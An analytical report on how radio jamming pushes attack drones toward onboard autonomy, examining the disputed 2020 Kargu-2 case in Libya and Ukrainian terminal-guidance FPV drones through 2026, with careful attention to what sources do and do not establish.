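# From remote piloting to onboard autonomy: drones under electronic jamming in Libya and Ukraine, 2020 to 2026

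## How jamming cuts off a drone's pilot, and what an onboard computer can take over

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Most of the small ones used in Ukraine have a pilot who flies them by radio from some kilometres away. An opponent can cut that link by transmitting enough noise on the right frequency, which is known as jamming. One way armed forces have responded is to give the drone a computer that can carry on without the pilot. The computer may hold a course, navigate, steer into a target or, in a few reported cases, pick the target. The first such report concerns Libya in 2020; the later ones come from Russia's war against Ukraine. People often call a drone "autonomous" whichever of these jobs its computer does, but the significance of each report depends on which ones it did.

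### An ordinary strike and its three uses of radio

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a cheap aircraft that usually has four propellers. Its pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera and flies it into the target, where its charge explodes. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is an account by a former Slovak officer who volunteered on an FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. In the best conditions, about 15 minutes passed between the request for a strike and the hit. His team's drones had no compass, no satellite navigation and no motion sensors to track position. The pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and directions from a navigator, who usually watched the same video along with pictures from the reconnaissance aircraft tracking the target.

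A strike like this needs two radio links. The pilot's transmitter sends commands to a receiver on the drone, and the drone sends video back on a separate channel to a receiver at the pilot's ground station. Many drones also depend on signals from navigation satellites, which an onboard receiver uses to calculate the drone's position. Short-range FPVs often do without satellite navigation. In *Eyewitness to war*, an account of a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, Schwennesen reports that crews assume it will fail near the front. Satellite navigation matters a great deal for larger drones that fly further.

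The textbook *EW 102* states that "you can only jam the receiver", so noise meant to block a pilot's commands has to reach the drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the drone then stops receiving instructions and either crashes or, if it has a return function, flies home. The pilot may still receive clear video from the drone after it stops responding to commands.

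A jammer that targets video has to get its noise to the pilot's ground station. The drone keeps flying and can still receive commands, but the pilot sees only static. The engineers Schwennesen met considered video jamming harder to solve than control jamming. Their control links had become hard to jam, but most FPVs still sent analogue video, which is easy to detect and overpower. They thought Russian crews were trying to block the pilot's view and had little interest in taking over the drone.

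An attacker can disrupt satellite navigation in two ways, both aimed at the drone's receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the drone cannot calculate its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the drone calculates a false position, possibly without any sign that something is wrong. *SoK* (2019), a survey of research on drone security, describes an experiment in which satellite jamming made drones drift, left them hard to control and disabled their return-to-home function. A drone that loses its commands and its satellite position at the same time may therefore be unable to return.

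### Why the link tends to fail near the target

Radio power thins out as it spreads. In free space, with nothing in the way, it falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot's 1-watt control transmitter is 10 km from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from it, with equal antennas and one shared frequency. Dividing each power by the square of its distance gives the relative strengths at the drone:

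- control signal: 1 ÷ 10² = 0.01
- jamming signal: 10 ÷ 1² = 10

The jammer's signal reaches the drone 1,000 times stronger than the pilot's. A factor of 10 comes from the jammer's greater power and a factor of 100 from its being closer. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), this is 30 dB. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic-warfare journal JED, calls this the jamming-to-signal ratio. Above 0 dB the jammer's signal is stronger than the pilot's, and below 0 dB the jamming usually fails. A transmitter close enough to the receiver can "burn through" the noise. In this example, the pilot would have to stand about 316 metres from the drone to match the jammer's signal strength there, or use a 1,000-watt transmitter from the original spot.

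If the drone keeps flying straight towards the jammer until it is 250 metres away, the jamming signal grows 16-fold. The control signal hardly changes, since the pilot's distance has increased only from 10 km to 10.75 km. The jammer's advantage therefore rises to about 18,500-fold, or 43 dB. The same shift happens in every attack, because the drone flies away from its pilot and towards its target, which is where a defender puts a jammer.

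This calculation overstates the jammer's advantage, though, because it assumes that the defender knows the frequency and puts all 10 watts on it. If the same power is spread evenly over 100 channels, the thousandfold advantage at 1 km shrinks to tenfold. Trees, hills and the design of the radio also change the result. Trench jammers with all-round antennas typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda, while directional ones can reach several kilometres if the crew knows where to point them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, gives the same 200 to 300 metres for the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds,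 during which the pilot is lining up the hit.

Jamming can also cut the link much earlier in the flight. CSIS describes a second Russian method, long-range jamming from large installations. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) records a 2024 complaint by the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact after launch. If a drone loses its pilot in the first few kilometres, a computer that takes over only for the last few hundred metres doesn't help.

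Video is harder to jam from the target because the receiver stays with the pilot. If the same 10-watt jammer is beside the target, 11 km from the ground station, and the drone sends 1 watt of video from 10 km, the jamming signal reaching the station is only about eight times (9 dB) stronger than the video, before accounting for any hills in the way. A small jammer at the target is therefore much more effective against commands than against video. This fits Schwennesen's account that the Russian systems that jam video work from high ground well behind the front, since height gives a jammer a clearer line to the pilots' receivers.

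A drone can lose its link without any jamming. Radio at these frequencies needs a more or less clear line between the antennas, and a drone that dives towards a trench drops behind trees, buildings and rises in the ground. Even over flat, open country, flying low weakens the signal. JED uses a standard formula that adds the wave reflected from the ground to the direct one. In this formula, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, and halving the height of either antenna cuts the power to a quarter. A drone that descends from 40 metres to 10 at the far end of a long link therefore keeps one sixteenth of its signal. Jajcay's team could not attack some targets because they were behind a hill or a tall building. In other cases the pilot climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it in after the signal was lost.

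By his count, 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning brought down about 3%, and interference from other drones brought down at least another 3%. These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and they don't separately count links lost behind terrain. Still, jamming was by far the largest radio cause he could quantify. Link loss is the moment when commands stop reaching the drone or video stops reaching the pilot, whatever the cause. A strike video that ends in static is not enough to identify that cause.

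Drone crews counter jamming in several ways. They change frequency manually or use radios that hop between frequencies. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study built on 38 interviews, finds that drones now use a wider range of frequencies than the available jammers can cover. Crews also relay signals through a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the first. They send commands and video by satellite, notably through Starlink, as the KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) describes, or over the mobile phone network. They can replace the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it, which is immune to radio noise but can snag on trees. They can also give part of the pilot's job to an onboard computer, which needs no link to do that part.

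### What the onboard computer can take over

*UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, notes that when an autonomous drone loses its command and video links, people on the ground can no longer direct it or watch its video, but it continues its mission. The significance of this depends on which functions the mission assigns to the computer. These functions can be roughly ranked by how much they leave for a person to decide.

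| Function | What the computer works out | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course | How to keep height, speed and direction steady | The direction, and everything after it |
| Visual navigation | Where the drone is | The route and the destination |
| Following a chosen target | Where one marked object has moved to, and how to reach it | The particular object |
| Recognising a class of object | Which shapes in view look like a tank, a truck or a person | The list of classes, and the choice among the objects found |
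| Selecting a target | Which particular object to strike | The area, the classes and the rule for choosing |

Holding course is the most limited of these tasks. CSIS describes a widely used system that shows the pilot how much the signal has degraded. When the pilot sees interference, they level the drone and switch on a kind of cruise control, which keeps it flying straight through the jammed zone. The pilot takes over again on the other side. The computer has no information about a target, so it cannot finish an attack this way.

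Visual navigation replaces the satellite signal. The computer finds the drone's position by comparing what the camera sees with stored pictures of the ground. A related technique estimates movement from how the ground shifts between frames. Ukraine's long-range drones need such methods because the Russian jamming belt along the border is about 60 km deep. According to CSIS, their planned routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, can now steer by stored images of terrain. Such a drone may cross a whole country with no live link, but it still goes only where its planners sent it. Snow or darkness can make the method less reliable because the ground may no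 longer look like the stored picture.

Following a chosen target is the onboard function that deals most directly with the jammer beside the tank. It is called terminal guidance when it steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has picked. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how it works. The pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square closes around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. If the pilot does this from outside the jammed zone, the attack no longer needs the radio link by the time the drone reaches the jamming. The software does not have to identify the object as a truck, let alone a military one. It follows a patch of the image, and it can lose that patch. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January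 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a loitering munition (an expendable drone that can circle before it dives), locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment.

To recognise a class of object, a neural network trained on many labelled pictures searches the camera's view and attaches a label and a score to what it finds. The developer Merlin Hipp demonstrated such a system for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In images of Russian vehicles, it gave scores as high as 90% to those in the foreground and lower scores to those further off. Distance matters because a target only a few pixels wide provides little detail for the network to use. A Ukrainian officer told the same outlet that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. Both armies also put out decoys,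 such as inflatable tanks, to make the software detect targets that aren't there.

Recognition software labels objects by their appearance. One system in the CSIS report distinguishes tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans, but it can't determine from a label's score who is inside a minivan. The drone also doesn't have to act on what the software recognizes. The software may only draw boxes around objects on the pilot's screen, which makes them easier for a tired pilot to spot.

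To select a target, the drone needs one more rule, such as attacking the first object in a given area whose score as a tank passes 80%. This takes little programming beyond recognition and terminal guidance, but a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, whom Euromaidan Press calls Jack, said that systems which search, identify, decide and engage without supervision remain extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. People still choose the area, the classes of object and the threshold, but the drone selects the particular vehicle after launch. If no person approves that target before the drone strikes it, the attack is fully autonomous.

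The ladder ranks functions by how much of the decision they take from people, not by how hard they are to engineer, and a drone can have a higher function without the lower ones. An FPV drone with terminal guidance may be unable to navigate. A long-range drone may navigate well but recognise nothing, because it flies to fixed coordinates. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, has argued against single scales of "levels of autonomy" for a related reason. The word "autonomy" covers three separate things: the relation between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision that has passed to it.

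### In, on and out of the loop

Human control over a machine is usually described in terms of a loop. The analyst Paul Scharre defined the three positions for diplomats in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, it proceeds on its own, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene. Scharre's main advice was to ask which position the human holds for each task separately. For weapons, the most important task is deciding to attack a particular target.

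A drone that only holds course or navigates leaves the choice of target to a person, who makes it before launch if the target is fixed, or over the link when the drone arrives. A drone that follows a truck marked by an operator also has a human in the loop for that choice, even if the link fails a second later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that United States policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The policy directive includes "fire and forget" missiles in that group. If a drone selects targets for itself, the human is on the loop while someone can watch and stop it, and out of the loop otherwise.

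Jamming affects the three arrangements differently. A supervisor on the loop needs video to see what the drone is about to do and a command link to prevent it, so losing either one ends the supervision. Unless the designers have made the drone break off when it loses the link, nobody can stop it once it is jammed, even if its makers describe it as supervised. With a person in the loop, the drone can still act on an approval given before the link fails, but that approval is based on the situation as the pilot last saw it. If a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, nobody can call the drone off.

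Even careful sources contradict themselves when they use "autonomous" without saying which task the drone performs alone. CSIS finds that autonomy, in the American military's sense of pursuing goals independently in complex surroundings, "is not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Yet the same report calls a strike "fully autonomous" when a pilot picks the target and the drone finishes the approach alone, and it says drones that lock on from beyond jamming range proceed without a human in the loop. That is true of the steering but not of the choice of target, and under the American directive the same drone has a human in the loop. CSIS also reports that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy and that its armed forces often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed.

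Official announcements can also be unclear about which tasks the computer performs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a test in which seven companies had to show that their drones could fly 2 km, "detect and acquire" a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it "in fully autonomous mode", with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry also says that a human still decides whether to strike. Both statements can be true if the pilot chose the vehicle and the computer flew the drone. But the ministry does not say whether the pilot or the computer detected the vehicle, so it is unclear whether the test covered terminal guidance alone or recognition as well.

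## Libya, 2020: the Kargu-2 and the UN Panel of Experts

In late May 2021, news outlets began reporting that a drone in Libya might have hunted down soldiers with nobody controlling it. They relied on two paragraphs of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document that six investigators had submitted to the Security Council that March. Their job was to find out who was breaking the arms embargo on Libya, in force since 2011. According to World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost*, the investigators mentioned the drone to fault Turkey for sending weapons to the war, not to warn about autonomous weapons.

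The war was between the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA), which Turkey supported, and forces allied with Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. At the end of 2019 Haftar's side controlled the roads into Tripoli and had the stronger air force. Turkey then sent warships, air defences, artillery, jammers and drones. The GNA went on the offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June. The Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target with an explosive charge. Its maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, sells it with both a manual and an autonomous mode.

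### The wording of paragraph 63

The Panel reported that artillery supported the GNA's offensive. It said armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating forces. The autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which the Panel called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

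The "or" in the first sentence leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and the Panel did not specify. The armed drones included the Bayraktar TB2, a much larger aircraft that a crew flies remotely. The Panel gave no date, place or target for any attack by a Kargu-2.

The Panel's wording also leaves it unclear whether the drones attacked autonomously or were only capable of doing so. "Programmed" may mean that someone set them to attack without an operator during this pursuit, or only that STM had built in the option. "Capability" suggests the second reading, and "remotely engaged" would fit a drone controlled by a person.

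"Find" is the word that most suggests a fully autonomous attack. Unlike an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, a weapon that also finds its target has to select one after launch. But the Panel did not explain what the Kargu-2 searched for or how it chose a target. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel listed the drone simply as a loitering munition.

The sentence may be mainly about the Harpy rather than the Kargu-2. The Panel also listed the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition designed in the 1980s, in its table of weapons sent to the GNA's side. A Harpy circles until it detects the emissions of an air-defence radar and then dives on the source, so it is designed to find targets without a link. In the next paragraph, the Panel credited "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with helping to defeat Haftar's Pantsir S-1s, Russian-made air-defence systems with radars, which are the kind of target the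 Harpy was built to attack. However, the Panel never made this connection, and it reported Pantsir losses even when the crews were not using radar, when a Harpy would have had nothing to home in on.

The Panel's description of the Kargu-2 as a "lethal autonomous weapons system" doesn't establish how it was used. The Panel did not define the term, and states had not agreed on a definition. Sari (2026) quotes recent wording from the chair of the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed such weapons since 2013. The wording covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human". Under this wording, a drone with a working autonomous mode would qualify even while a soldier was flying it manually.

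### The evidence behind it

The Panel attached no footnote to either sentence about autonomous weapons. A note to the heading above them lists the sources for the Panel's whole account of how the course of the war changed: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, a policy brief, an article from the Middle East Institute, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. Readers cannot tell which of these support the claim about data links. The paragraph's only reference for the Kargu-2 is to an annex with an infographic on the weapon.

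The Panel documented other attacks far more fully. In January 2020 a drone strike hit a military academy in Tripoli, and the Panel annexed a report in which Libyan military engineers identified the missile from its fragments, with lists of the dead and injured. The Panel published no comparable evidence for a Kargu-2 strike.

The Panel may have had better evidence than the public has seen. Under its rules, it could use social media as evidence only if independent or technical sources corroborated it, and it kept in secure UN archives any material that might expose its sources. Those rules are a reason to take the claim seriously, but outsiders still cannot check it.

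### "Significant casualties"

The Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The belief that it reported or hinted at such a death depends largely on one sentence in paragraph 64. After describing the Pantsirs' defeat, the Panel wrote, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" refers to the Pantsirs, because a passive electro-optical role means aiming by camera with the radar off, which a retreating soldier cannot do. The casualties were therefore lost air-defence systems. Their crews may well have died with them, but the Panel did not say so, and it attributed the losses to armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

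Several early readers took the sentence to be about Haftar's men. James Vincent of The Verge did so in an otherwise careful June 2021 article, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints for law students. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first drew wide attention to the passage, apparently did too. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cites the phrase as one reason he thought the Panel strongly implied deaths. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) also said the experts implied that soldiers had probably died.

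People very likely died in the retreat. But Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out at the time that the GNA's side was also firing howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

Some of the coverage went well beyond the Panel's text. EurAsian Times reproduces a Business Insider headline about a "rogue killer drone" that attacked "without being instructed to". The Panel had written that the weapons were programmed to attack, which is nearly the opposite. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributes to the Panel the phrase "autonomous mode" and a statement that the drones attacked "without further human intervention", neither of which appears in the Panel's two paragraphs.

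Other outlets were more careful in the body of the article than at the top. Connecticut Public (2021) announced the weapon's "wartime debut" and then noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death. It also dated the event to a skirmish in March 2020. The GNA's offensive began that month, but the Panel gave no date for a Kargu-2 attack, and in its table it listed 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2 transfer.

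### Whose drones the jamming stopped

In paragraph 63, the Panel described jamming by the GNA's side. Citing a single confidential source, it wrote that the Koral, a Turkish electronic-warfare system, had neutralised the armed drones and small reconnaissance drones of Haftar's forces. In paragraph 64, it reported that the Pantsir crews switched to their cameras to avoid GNA jamming.

In its account of the campaign, the Panel did not report that Haftar's forces jammed a Kargu-2 or that any operator lost the link to one. This makes Libya a poor example of the jamming problem that FPV crews face in Ukraine. If operators did send Kargu-2s to attack without a link, they could have had reasons other than jamming, since a drone that needs no link can fly behind hills and its operator can leave after launching it. The Koral might also have disrupted friendly radio links, as Ukrainian jammers later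 did to the FPV team in the Donbas, but the Panel did not mention this.

STM now promotes the Kargu partly on its resistance to jamming. According to Janes, the company claims the drone can operate despite electronic warfare and without satellite navigation, at ranges up to 10 km. This helps explain why an army might buy one today, but it isn't evidence of how anyone used the drone in 2020.

### The maker's denial

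STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks by itself. He told Nikkei Asia, as relayed by EurAsian Times, that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes. He said the company used autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", which leaves a person to select the target.

However, an operator can cancel an attack only over a working link. Güleryüz was describing a drone that stays connected, while the Panel had described one that could attack without a connection. His account contradicts the Panel's only if STM never built a mode that works without a link, which is hard to accept given the company's own marketing. Vincent quotes STM's description of "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. George Mason University's *Autonomous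 weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) also reports that STM claimed autonomous attack capabilities for the drone.

İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded more. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey could field the capability "technologically", but that its forces only engage targets they have identified with complete certainty. He added that a human also controls the drone's flight to the target, whereas Güleryüz had said the drone navigates autonomously. Demir was describing how the Turkish armed forces give the final order, but the Panel did not say who launched the Kargu-2s. If Libyan operators did, Turkish procedure does not show what they chose to do.

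Neither the advertising nor the denials are strong evidence. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that a contractor's claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a bad actor's assurances that a human stays in the loop. STM's later publicity also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In a 2025 press release, STM called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" but described a test in which it dived on its target "under operator control".

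### What analysts made of the case

UNIDIR concluded that it was impossible to say whether autonomous warfare had begun in Libya. If the drones only locked on to a target and tracked it by camera, they belonged with heat-seeking missiles and similar older weapons. In the terms used for Ukraine, that would be terminal guidance. If they could carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR's informed guess, made without examining a drone, was that they were somewhere in between, with software that could pick out moving objects and perhaps distinguish people from cars.

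Kallenborn pointed out that witnesses could not have settled whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, because it looks the same from the ground in either mode. He and McDonald disagreed about how to read the Panel's report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning guided the attacks, while McDonald was doubtful. But neither claimed to know whether the drone had operated autonomously. McDonald said it could do so but that "we don't necessarily know if it was", and Kallenborn told George Mason University, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Kallenborn saw the open question as whether even one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans.

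Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over whether a robot had killed someone for the first time missed the more important issues. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and whether commanders kept it to areas without civilians. Attacking retreating forces raises another problem, because the law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and image-recognition software may not detect that a man on the ground is unconscious. The Panel recorded violations of the laws of war elsewhere in its report but made no finding on whether anyone used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

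The UN issued a correction to the report on 18 May 2021, but it changed only an entry about Italy's correspondence with the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The correction also came out before the headlines, so it isn't evidence that the Panel stood by paragraph 63 under criticism.

Later scholarship varies in how much of the doubt it reports. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Autonomous Drones*, write that the Panel "suggested" a drone had attacked in a fully autonomous mode. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) introduces the Kargu-2 as a leading example of munitions that detect and attack targets autonomously, and adds that it "was deployed on battlefields in Libya". Both statements are defensible, but together they read as if an autonomous attack had been documented there. The uncertainty about Libya also affects every later claim to a first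 autonomous killing, including the Ukrainian one that Small Wars Journal (2026) describes.

The Panel was appointed to investigate breaches of the embargo, and its firmest finding is that Turkey committed one by supplying Kargu-2s. The GNA's side probably used some of them against Haftar's forces, though the Panel identified no particular strike. The Panel's statement about data links comes from specialists with access to confidential sources, and together with STM's advertising it makes an autonomous attack in Libya a real possibility. This evidence isn't enough to treat the case as the first known autonomous killing, and it doesn't support the idea that jamming caused the Kargu-2 to operate autonomously.

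## Ukrainian FPV drones that finish the attack after the link fails

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Ukrainian attacks in 2025 on abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied Ukrainian village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary exploding quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, call sign Lipa, then tried a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down, but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the hit, but it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

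The New York Times names the crew, place and target of this attack, which the UN Panel did not do for Libya, and reports that the link failed during the dive. Two soldiers chose the building and the drone then steered itself into it, which is terminal guidance. That guidance may not be the only reason this attempt succeeded where two others failed. In a passage on the Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, the Times credits the drone's resistance to jamming partly to backup communications, frequency hopping and visual navigation, which may have helped it reach the point where Lipa could lock on.

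### From the mark to the impact

The pilot flies by hand for most of the trip, and the drone flies the last part itself. The Times watched a test of this last part at NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company whose Underdog module attaches to other makers' drones. The test pilot, Janusz, sat in a van and moved a white square over the image of a black SUV on a farm road less than a mile away. A window opened with a stabilized close-up of the car. He selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared, and he took his hands off the controls. The drone then dived at the car by itself.

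In general, tracking software of this kind stores a small picture of the patch that the pilot marked. In each new video frame, it searches near the patch's last position for the closest match. It measures how far the match is from where it should be in the frame, and the flight software steers to correct the difference. The program also has to keep updating the stored picture as the drone approaches, because a truck looks much larger and sharper at 50 metres than at 500.

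The drone keeps going if the link drops, but the pilot can still intervene while the link holds. Janusz let the drone get almost to the SUV's windscreen before he took back control and banked away, then did the same from a greater height. CSIS found that VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting kit, gives the pilot more limited control, allowing small corrections to the dive while the link lasts.

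Many systems now combine tracking with some target recognition. The Fourth Law, the company that demonstrated a lock on a truck to CSIS, makes the TFL-1, which steers an FPV over roughly its last 500 metres. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the head of the company's test team says the TFL-1's network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The Bumblebee draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before its pilot notices them. In both cases a person still designates the target. DroneXL (2026) describes this as the first level of The Fourth Law's plan for autonomy, at which "a human picks every single target".

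Recognition software does, however, change the pilot's role in choosing a target. Instead of searching the ground, finding a truck and marking it, the pilot accepts one of, say, three objects that the software has outlined in green. The pilot is then choosing only among the software's selections and may never look closely at what it left out.

### How the software loses a target

Smoke or dust can hide the marked patch altogether. The software must then predict where the target will reappear or stop tracking it. Poor light removes the contrast the software uses to tell the patch from its surroundings. Thermal cameras help at night, but the Bumblebees that the Times described had none and flew only by day. Fog, rain and snow also weaken both ordinary and infrared cameras, according to CSIS.

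The software can also confuse similar objects. If two similar trucks pass each other, the closest match in the next frame may be the wrong truck. Each time the software refreshes its stored picture of the target, it can also absorb a little of the background, until it is following the background instead. Either fault could explain why the Russian Lancet swerved into debris. NORDA's test avoided most of these difficulties because Janusz flew in daylight over open fields, chasing one slow car with no other traffic around it.

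A decoy can defeat the attack even if the tracking works perfectly, because the pilot may mark an inflatable tank as the target. CSIS says recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the technology's main problems.

A drone that tracks its target successfully may still do little damage. CSIS reports that crews expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means somewhere on the tank or trench. In April 2025, according to the New York Times, Bumblebees attacked a moving armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and heavy protective material. The vehicle kept moving after the first drone hit it, and a second drone immobilised it.

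### The tank at 20 kilometres and the intercepted video

A pilot from Ukraine's 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters about hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Without the guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it" (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). The 20 km is the distance of the strike, and Hunder does not give the distance over which the drone flew itself.

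Hunder presents the strike as an example of drones getting through jamming, but he doesn't say when Mex lost the link or what broke it. At 20 km, hills or the curve of the Earth could have blocked the signal without any jamming. Mex's account is good evidence that an experienced user considered terminal guidance essential at that range, but it doesn't establish whether jamming or a blocked line of sight broke the link.

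He also said the system has its own "memory bank", trained on motorcycles, cars and similar objects, so it does more than follow a patch of pixels. If he sets a point during the approach while still 2 or 3 km from a car, he said, the system "will already adjust to it". Apparently the pilot can mark the target roughly and the software moves the mark to the nearest object it recognises. This helps when the picture is shaky and grainy. But when two vehicles are close together, the software may determine which one the drone follows, and the pilot has to notice any mistake before the link fails.

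In the second episode, the Russian Telegram channel NIP Tysk published the video feed of a Ukrainian FPV that Russian forces had reportedly intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the video, drawing on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Early in the flight, the display shows several warnings that the drone has lost its control signal. At 56 seconds, a menu appears and the system waits for the pilot to confirm a target. At one minute and two seconds, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the locked point without further input.

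The reported order of events does not confirm the headline's claim that the guidance bypassed the jamming. All the signal losses that Euromaidan Press describes came before the lock, and the pilot must have regained control after them, because he went on to aim. Euromaidan Press reports no further loss during the final dive, so the drone may or may not have needed to guide itself by then. The warning also does not identify what caused the earlier losses.

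Even so, the video is useful because neither a manufacturer nor the Ukrainian army released it to advertise the system. It shows a person confirming a target about six seconds after the prompt, though he may have been watching that target for longer. Defense Express pointed out that the pilot still has to fly the drone to a point where it can lock on.

### From trials in 2023 to wide use in 2026

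According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies were seriously working on machine vision by mid-2023. Russia's Lancet-3 was using it by the end of that year. In Ukraine, the demand came largely from pilots. Nazar Bigun, a physicist, started a volunteer workshop in early 2023 that eventually built 200 FPVs a month. Crews told him and his colleagues that fewer and fewer attacks were succeeding as the Russians put up nets, cages and jammers. In 2024 he co-founded NORDA Dynamics and spent much of the year testing what became the Underdog.

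Small teams were making their own versions at the same time. In *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024), a pilot in Ukraine's Presidential Brigade said his unit fitted FPVs with software trained by volunteer engineers, for $100 to $200 each. The state bought 10,000 drones with AI functions of some kind in 2024, according to CSIS, or about 0.5 per cent of the almost 2 million drones Ukraine contracted that year.

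The Bumblebee entered combat that winter. A pilot who tested it near Kupiansk in December 2024 told the Times that the manufacturer's engineers stayed on call and changed the software as crews reported faults. An early attack hit the entrance of a root cellar, and in January 2025 a Bumblebee stopped a moving supply truck. By spring, according to the manufacturer's pamphlet, the drones had made more than 1,000 combat flights, and Russian engineers had taken one apart and published their findings.

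Underdog's maker, NORDA, says its first modules could steer a drone over the last 400 metres, and that its fifth software version had extended this to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. RBC-Ukraine reported that the defence ministry had certified the TFL-1 module and that around 20 brigades were using it. When the drone manufacturer Vyriy began mass production of an FPV with TFL-1 built in, The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most front-line drones would have such guidance within six to nine months. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* adds that crews earned an extra point for each confirmed target they destroyed with a guided drone. They could spend the points on equipment, which gave them another reason to use the guidance.

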